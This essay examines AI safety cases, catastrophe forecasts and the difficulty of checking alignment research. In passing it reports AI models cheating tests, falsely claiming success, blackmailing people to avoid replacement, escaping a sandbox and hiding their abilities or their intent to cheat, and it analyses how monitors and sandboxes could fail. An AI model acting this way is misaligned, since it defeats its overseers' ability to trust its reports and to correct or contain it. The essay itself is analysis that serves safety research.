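In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a probability needs support from past frequencies or a well-tested theory. Insurers have records of car crashes, and astronomers can calculate the paths of asteroids, but forecasts of extinction caused by AI have neither kind of support. They rest on personal judgement, which looks more exact than it is when written as a number. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good record on ordinary questions doesn't establish skill at forecasting very rare events, because the usual scoring hardly penalises people who get tiny probabilities wrong.

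That criticism of the numbers is largely right. But a government that refuses to use them still has to decide what to do, and its decision will depend on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. Writing the estimate down lets other people question it. The range can be useful too, because some measures are justified even if the AI specialists are far too pessimistic. With about eight billion people alive, the superforecasters' 0.38% corresponds to about 30 million expected deaths, enough to justify cheap measures such as mandatory incident reports.

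Multiplying the probability of extinction by the number of people who would die could justify almost anything, since a one-in-a-million risk still corresponds to 8,000 expected deaths. Forecasts therefore support policies that make sense across the whole range of estimates better than they support a costly ban that makes sense only at the highest estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor also prefer policies that don't depend on settling the dispute.

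### How a safety case works

A safety case consists mainly of written reasons, while a forecast may give only a number. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Operators of aircraft and nuclear plants have long used such reports. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) adds that the argument must be defensible, and so able to withstand attempts to refute it.

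Suppose a company wants to let an AI model write software on its internal computers. A small part of its safety case might look like this:

- **Claim:** the model will not copy itself to computers outside the company.
- **Argument:** to do so, it would have to get through a block on the network and escape the notice of a monitoring program.
- **Evidence:** testers failed to get through the block in 200 attempts, and the monitor caught 97 of 100 staged escapes.

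By the rule of three, the 200 failed attempts give an upper bound of 1.5% on the chance of getting through the block. The monitor missed 3% of the staged escapes. Multiplying these gives 0.045% per attempt, or about one in 2,200, but only if the two defences fail independently. If the trick that gets through the block also hides the traffic from the monitor, the chance could be as high as 1.5%.

Someone also has to judge that the testers were as skilful as the model would be, that real escapes would resemble staged ones, and that the model has no other way out. The company has no record of models escaping for good to check these judgements against, so readers of the safety case have to decide how much to trust them. The structure of the case helps readers find these judgements.

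### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably ignited on a hot pipe in a compartment beside one of the tanks.

The Nimrod had a safety case, completed only the year before. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the work for the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The pipe had been in the aircraft for decades, and preparing the case was the best opportunity anyone had to notice the danger. In November 2004, while the work was under way, a hot-air pipe burst in another Nimrod.

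Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the Nimrod's safety case was "riddled with errors" and had missed the key dangers. BAE Systems had presented its work as finished although it had left more than 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. The ministry's team accepted the work without checking it properly, and QinetiQ supported that decision without properly reading the reports. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which led the people involved to treat the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already thought. He suggested calling such documents "risk cases", so that their writers would look for dangers instead of reassurance.

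A careful team could have found the Nimrod's fault, since engineers understood fuel leaks and hot pipes. The accident is therefore evidence that people can write a bad safety case when a good one is possible. AI developers face the same temptation to confirm what they believe, and they must write safety cases for systems they understand much less well.

### How much confidence a case deserves

If a safety case depends on eight claims and its readers are 95% sure of each, they should be much less than 95% sure of the conclusion. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all eight claims are true is 0.95^8, or about 66%. In the worst case, the doubts don't overlap and add up to 40%, leaving 60%. To guarantee 99% confidence overall, readers would need to be about 99.9% sure of each claim. They would also have to allow for the chance that the argument connecting the claims is flawed, as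 with the collider calculations.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Stephen Barrett and colleagues tried to put such numbers on an example safety case for the claim that a model could not help with serious cyberattacks. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that requires assessors to write down reasons why a step might be wrong, called "defeaters", and answer each one. They found the numbers hard to justify, but trying to produce them helped improve the case. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, they had several language models act as a panel of experts who revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. Similar models may share the same mistake, so the estimates could be reproducible and still wrong.

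As with reactor risk models, the hardest claim to quantify is that the list of dangers is complete. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that developers' lists will always miss some dangers, partly because a very capable AI could do things that nobody could have expected. This objection is strong against a claim that the risk is tiny, but weaker when the claim is about a model with modest abilities, which could cause a catastrophe in fewer ways.

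### Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains one of the most detailed public arguments that existing AI models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The part on misalignment chiefly concerns Mythos 5 and a model that Anthropic calls Model 2. It makes eight main claims, which cover these possibilities:

| What could go wrong | What Anthropic claims |
|---|---|
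| Models have dangerous abilities that they hide | Strong hidden abilities are unlikely |
| Models misbehave in ways Anthropic knows about | Expected harm is low, and safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe |
| Models have a severe hidden flaw that appears only in some situations | Expected harm is low, and safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe |
| Models have a severe hidden flaw that affects their behaviour generally | Very unlikely, and safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe |
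| Somebody deliberately makes a model misaligned | The risk is low |
| Anthropic has overlooked a kind of danger | Its analysis of threats is sufficient |

The safeguards are least dependable against a general hidden flaw, so the argument depends heavily on such a flaw being very unlikely. Anthropic gives four reasons to think so. It judges a hidden flaw "unlikely" based on each of two reasons, its experience with earlier models and its alignment tests of these particular models. It judges one "somewhat unlikely" based on each of the other two, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial and the training that these models received.

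Four moderately strong pieces of evidence can together justify high confidence, but only if they would fail for different reasons. Suppose each piece is five times as probable for a sound model as for a flawed one. If the four are independent, their combined likelihood ratio is 625, and someone who began at even odds should be 99.8% sure that the model is sound. If a hidden flaw that could produce one of them would produce all four, the ratio is only 5 and that person should be 83% sure. Some overlap seems likely, because Anthropic's confidence in its earlier models presumably comes partly from similar tests. The company acknowledges that its argument is limited by the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes. It also warns that abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models grow.

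The same report revealed that an earlier assurance had been too favourable. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons were off for 11 months in conversations with contractors. Anthropic therefore downgraded the verdict it had given in February. The mistake could be found without a catastrophe because anyone with access can check whether a filter is on. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but the filters are also one of the easiest parts of a safety case to verify.

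METR reviewed the misalignment argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication, but removed nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi writes that METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk is low. Reviewers who work only from a developer's report can find weak reasoning in it, but they would struggle to discover a fact the developer had missed, such as a filter that wasn't running.

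Anthropic is less reassuring in its filing to sell shares to the public, where it warns that AI might advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The warning doesn't contradict the risk report, which is about existing models. It also isn't an estimate of likelihood, since companies have a legal incentive to warn investors of everything that might go wrong.

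### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI's recent incidents happened during training and testing, before the company had to justify a release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers write structured safety documents before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants would be hard.

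OpenAI's guidelines cover training that doesn't reward bad behaviour, sandboxes, and monitoring. OpenAI wants developers to check their training data for tasks that reward cheating and to keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. It also recommends tracking how often a model recognises tests and setting a level at which work must stop. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to training, not to the use of finished models.

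Some of the proposals address the failures that Haddon-Cave found. The Chinese business journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, reports that a member of another team must write a dissent looking for flaws in each safety case, and that the training team must answer it. The head of safety, the chief scientist and a research leader can each veto the training run. If nobody responds to an urgent alert in time, training stops automatically. Such a rule might have shortened the escape of 20 September. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and the dissenter is a colleague of the people whose project is at stake.

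In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi calls the guidelines a good list to aim for but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. Developers would then have more precursors to study, and a successful safeguard wouldn't hide a change in the model's tendencies.

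By 18 November OpenAI described safety cases as a process it had introduced. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes. If they fail, that is useful evidence that the sandboxes can contain models of similar ability, but weaker evidence that the sandboxes can contain the model in training, which may become better at escaping than any model that tested them.

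The outside assessments that OpenAI announced in November are meant to complement its safety cases. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo Research will have six people at the company for four months to assess four claims:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff used them.
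- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Apollo will publish its conclusions along with the questions it couldn't answer. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. These terms should let assessors learn more than METR could from a written report, although thezvi points out that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

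Assessors can investigate all four claims without waiting for a catastrophe. The claim about past attempts depends on the claim about detection, because a search of the records can find only attempts that left recognisable signs. Apollo could test detection with planted examples of subversion, but, like planted flaws, these may be easier to find than real ones.

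## Whether alignment research is harder to check than capabilities research

Capabilities researchers can usually measure whether they have succeeded, for example by timing a training run. Alignment researchers who want to show that a powerful system is safe have no such measurement, so they have to write a safety case and persuade people to accept it.

The difference in how easily people can check alignment and capabilities research matters more as AI agents take over research, because people can safely delegate a task only if they can tell whether an agent did it well. If capabilities research is much easier to check, agents could help build powerful systems faster without speeding up the work that makes them safe. Griffin (2026) of UK AISI therefore asks, in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, whether developers can automate alignment research as fast as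 capabilities research.

Most alignment papers claim something narrower than that a powerful system is safe, such as that a training method reduces flattery or that a monitor catches most staged escapes. Other researchers can repeat these measurements, so the results can be as solid as those of capabilities research. It is harder to judge how far the results together support the claim that a system won't cause a catastrophe.

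### Misleading assessments without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues examine a popular plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to align the next. People and the current agents study the new agent and estimate the probability that it isn't scheming, meaning strategically pursuing a hidden goal. If this overall safety assessment is reassuring enough, the developer puts the new agent to work, and it helps to assess its own successor.

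Bowkis and colleagues worry that agents doing alignment research could produce a convincing assessment that is wrong, even with no intention of sabotage. They set aside the possibilities that the agents sabotage the research or that nobody finds a way to align the next agent. In the second case, the developer would at least know the plan had failed.

A task is "crisp" if experts can reliably agree on whether an answer is right, as with a mathematical proof, and "fuzzy" if there is no clear standard. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even though it is hard to define exactly what a bus looks like. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically flawed. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments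 and Einstein's special theory of relativity led physicists to abandon the idea.

A safety assessment includes at least two tasks of this kind: judging how much results on proxies reveal about the real danger, and combining many results whose errors may be related.

Suppose agents write ten papers, each with evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, and all ten rely on the same theory of how models acquire their characters. If the theory is right, the papers together reduce the chance of scheming to 0.1%. If it is wrong, they are worthless, and the chance remains at the 20% that people assumed before reading them. With a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, the overall chance of scheming is

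0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 2.1%

That is about 20 times the figure for someone who took the theory for granted, even if every experiment was sound.

Comparing the papers two at a time may not reveal how their errors are related. Suppose two papers each have an independent, even chance of being wrong, and a third is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong. Any two would look unrelated, but at least one of the three would always be wrong.

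Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why people would find it harder to catch them in AI research:

- Training on human approval removes the errors that judges notice and leaves the ones they miss, as Wentworth also warned.
- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of a test to the model taking it.
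- Agents built from the same model share its errors.
- Agents can produce so much research that people review it in a hurry and miss connections between results.
- The argument that a superhuman system is safe may use ideas that no person can follow.

The effect of training on what reviewers see may be the most worrying of these. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors and reviewers would catch 90. If training removes 80 of those 90, reviewers find only ten and may conclude that the work is nine times as reliable. But the work still contains the same ten errors that reviewers can't see, so training has made people more confident without reducing the hidden errors.

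Existing models produce work that looks better than it is. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Researchers could catch these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible, so the figures don't measure how often models make errors that nobody catches.

In physics, later experiments usually correct researchers' errors. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't rely on this, because a developer might release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake in its assessment. They want agents that do fuzzy tasks well from the start, and discuss two ways to train them. Developers could train agents on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over, but they would need a way to check that it had. Or they could use scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge work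 they couldn't judge alone. In one version, two AIs debate a claim until a person has only one point to settle. But settling that point may itself require a difficult judgement, and existing methods don't provide a way to combine answers whose errors are related.

The paper includes no experiment of its own. It explains how the plan could go wrong, but can't say how likely that is.

### Agents tested on ten measurable failures

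In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* tested AI agents on alignment problems that researchers can measure. It covers ten failures:

- sycophancy
- jailbreaks, in which a user disguises a harmful request to get past a model's refusals
- prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing
- power seeking
- deception
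- hallucination, here meaning claims that a given source doesn't support
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, spent about half an hour applying it to a small model, received a score and shared the result with the other agents. On each test, a method's score was the fraction of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect result, so an improvement from 60% to 80% scored one half. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five tests, so a method had to improve the result on every test to score above zero overall.

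For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and appeared in almost all the audits, in which another AI invented conversations to provoke the failure. The best method for deception closed 82% of the gap.

The study also paid 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

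This comparison favours the agents, as noted in the study. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winning score was the best of roughly 150, some of which were high by luck. If random variation typically moved a score by 3 points, the best of 150 equally good methods would score about 8 points too high on average. The unseen test is better evidence that the methods work, because the agents couldn't pick out lucky results on it.

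A monitor also flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the flagged attempts was included in the reported results. The study warns that its agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that agents more determined to cheat might tamper with the scoring.

In a more ambitious experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet had chosen its data to do well on that audit, which covered only the same ten failures.

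The study doesn't claim that its results apply to open-ended research that people find hard to supervise. It didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Agents also have nothing to optimise if a failure is too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test for it.

The tests could give conflicting results even for the failures they measured. In one experiment, agents could use only unusually novel methods to reduce sycophancy. Their best method scored higher than the ordinary one on the tests they were optimising but worse in the audit, where it was barely better than no treatment. When results conflict like this, someone has to judge which to believe.

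The study is compatible with the argument by Bowkis and colleagues. It shows that agents can quickly produce useful results when a test defines success, but not that people could combine 1,601 such results into a reliable judgement about a powerful system.

### What the two fields share

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, they check whether a measurement improved. In "normal science", they also have to interpret experiments, but they can test an interpretation with further experiments or check the mathematics. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue about the work.

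Capabilities research has plenty of the first kind and some of the second. Carlsmith counts much of alignment research as normal science too. For example, one experiment found that penalising a model for writing down its intention to cheat taught it to hide the intention but not to stop cheating. He thinks this research has advantages over much of biology, because researchers can examine and change any part of a model and repeat experiments quickly. Such work also often needs less computing power than capabilities research.

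Carlsmith calls research "conceptual" when people have to decide whether to trust it before they can test its answers. A forecast of the next fifty years is conceptual in this sense, but relativity, though a great theoretical advance, is not, because physicists could test its predictions. Conceptual alignment research includes overall strategies, theories of how AI might become dangerous, and at least part of any safety case. People have a much weaker record of settling questions like these than questions in the experimental sciences.

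Capabilities researchers face these problems too. A company planning its next models has to judge which ideas will work, and an AI adviser could mislead it by flattering its managers' opinions. A high score on a programming test may also reflect cheating. The August study's check of general ability was quite crude and would usually miss a fall of less than about 11 percentage points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten of its main experiments. Claims that a model can't do something dangerous are also claims about capability, and a model could make them look true by hiding its abilities.

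The clearest contrast is therefore between kinds of claim, and both fields make more than one kind:

| Claim | How people check it | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| This change speeds up training | Time a run | The team loses a few days |
| This training reduces flattery | Run tests and audits | Users complain and the developer retrains the model |
| This research plan will produce a much better model | Use judgement, then wait for the model | The company loses time and money |
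| This system won't seize power when it can | Use judgement, based on proxies | Nobody may be able to correct the mistake |

Carlsmith finds the similarities somewhat reassuring. Companies want AI to design products and cure diseases, so they have a strong incentive to learn how to evaluate open-ended work, and alignment researchers could use the same methods. But companies might automate capabilities research first and develop these methods too late, or only with the help of much more dangerous systems.

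### Which errors show themselves in use

Griffin thinks the fields differ in whether researchers can get feedback that is both direct and reasonably safe. Suppose a developer wants to train an AI to make money. It could reward the AI for profits in a simulated trading account, then in a real one, and finally for legally raising a company's value. Each stage gives more direct feedback and carries more risk, but even at the last stage a reckless developer could probably fail several times and learn from it. Similarly, a good idea in capabilities research eventually improves a model's performance, even if nobody can tell at first that the idea is good.

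The direct test of alignment research's final claim is the critical try itself. Safe tests, such as asking experts whether a piece of alignment research looks good, may not measure the right thing. Griffin suspects there may be few tests in between. He claims that feedback on capabilities research is usually safe to get, though the research itself could produce a dangerous system. Carlsmith similarly argues that a company can restart a training run ruined by an AI's cheating, but may not get another chance if the cheating leaves a flaw in a safety case.

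Both fields have exceptions. Many alignment errors become apparent in use, as when a chatbot flatters its users. Some capabilities errors are never discovered. For example, a company that wrongly abandons a promising method may never learn what it missed, though it can survive without knowing.

The difference therefore matters most for alignment errors that give no clear sign before a catastrophe. Nobody knows how common such errors are. Someone who expects lessons from weaker systems to carry over will think they are rare and that alignment research is not much harder to check than other science.

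### When systems exceed their evaluators

People can often measure a skill they don't have. Someone who can't follow a chess program's strategy can still see that it wins, and an engineer can time a program without understanding how it works. But many checks on alignment depend on understanding what the system is doing, so they are likely to become less reliable as systems surpass the people checking them.

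Even some optimists accept this. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what models produce. Once they can't, he expects the work to feel like improving a score on a test they can't look at and don't fully trust. His team worked for much of 2025 on getting models to do hard fuzzy tasks, but he reported little progress. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* adds that the misaligned characters researchers have found in models so far were all easy to recognise. Success in correcting them is therefore weak evidence about flaws that people couldn't recognise.

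Leike's best answer is that people only need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a superhuman system themselves. They can check the AI's work because it is in their own field, and if people could eventually work out how to align a superhuman system, so could the AI. Leike had made the related argument that evaluating alignment research is easier than producing it in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours.

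Leike also points to progress that Anthropic can measure. Earlier models would often blackmail people in tests to avoid being replaced. After some simple changes to training, he writes, the rate of this kind of misbehaviour fell to essentially zero, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5. He wrote this in January 2026. Anthropic later disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests, a different kind of misbehaviour that the earlier result hadn't ruled out.

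A reader of Leike's post objected that human-level work from AI may be less trustworthy than the same work from people. Scientists catch errors partly because different groups make different mistakes, but copies of one model may all make the same ones. Agents also make small judgements throughout their work, such as which results to plot, so reviewers can't check those judgements separately. Carlsmith also notes that people trust a colleague's research partly because they have good reason to think the colleague is trying to get it right, and they may not have such evidence about an AI.

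Researchers can test some of these methods before they need them. Carlsmith suggests withholding recent results in string theory from an AI's training data, then asking physicists from other specialities to rediscover them with the AI's help. If the physicists reliably reach the right answers, that is some evidence that people can supervise work beyond their own expertise. Researchers could also train an AI on easy problems and see whether it does well on harder ones that they can still mark. This second test wouldn't work on a scheming AI that behaved well only when people could check its answers. It is also harder to run on conceptual questions, which have few agreed answers to compare with.

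In a later comment, Carlsmith says that without a specific reason to think otherwise, people should expect alignment research to be about as hard to automate as other sophisticated work. He thinks the difficulty of evaluating alignment research is such a reason. Alignment research probably becomes even harder to check relative to capabilities research when the final safety claim is being judged. Small steps between generations of AI would help, because people would have to judge work only slightly beyond what they had judged before. But small steps also mean more assessments, each relying on agents approved in an earlier assessment, so one early mistake could undermine all the later assessments.
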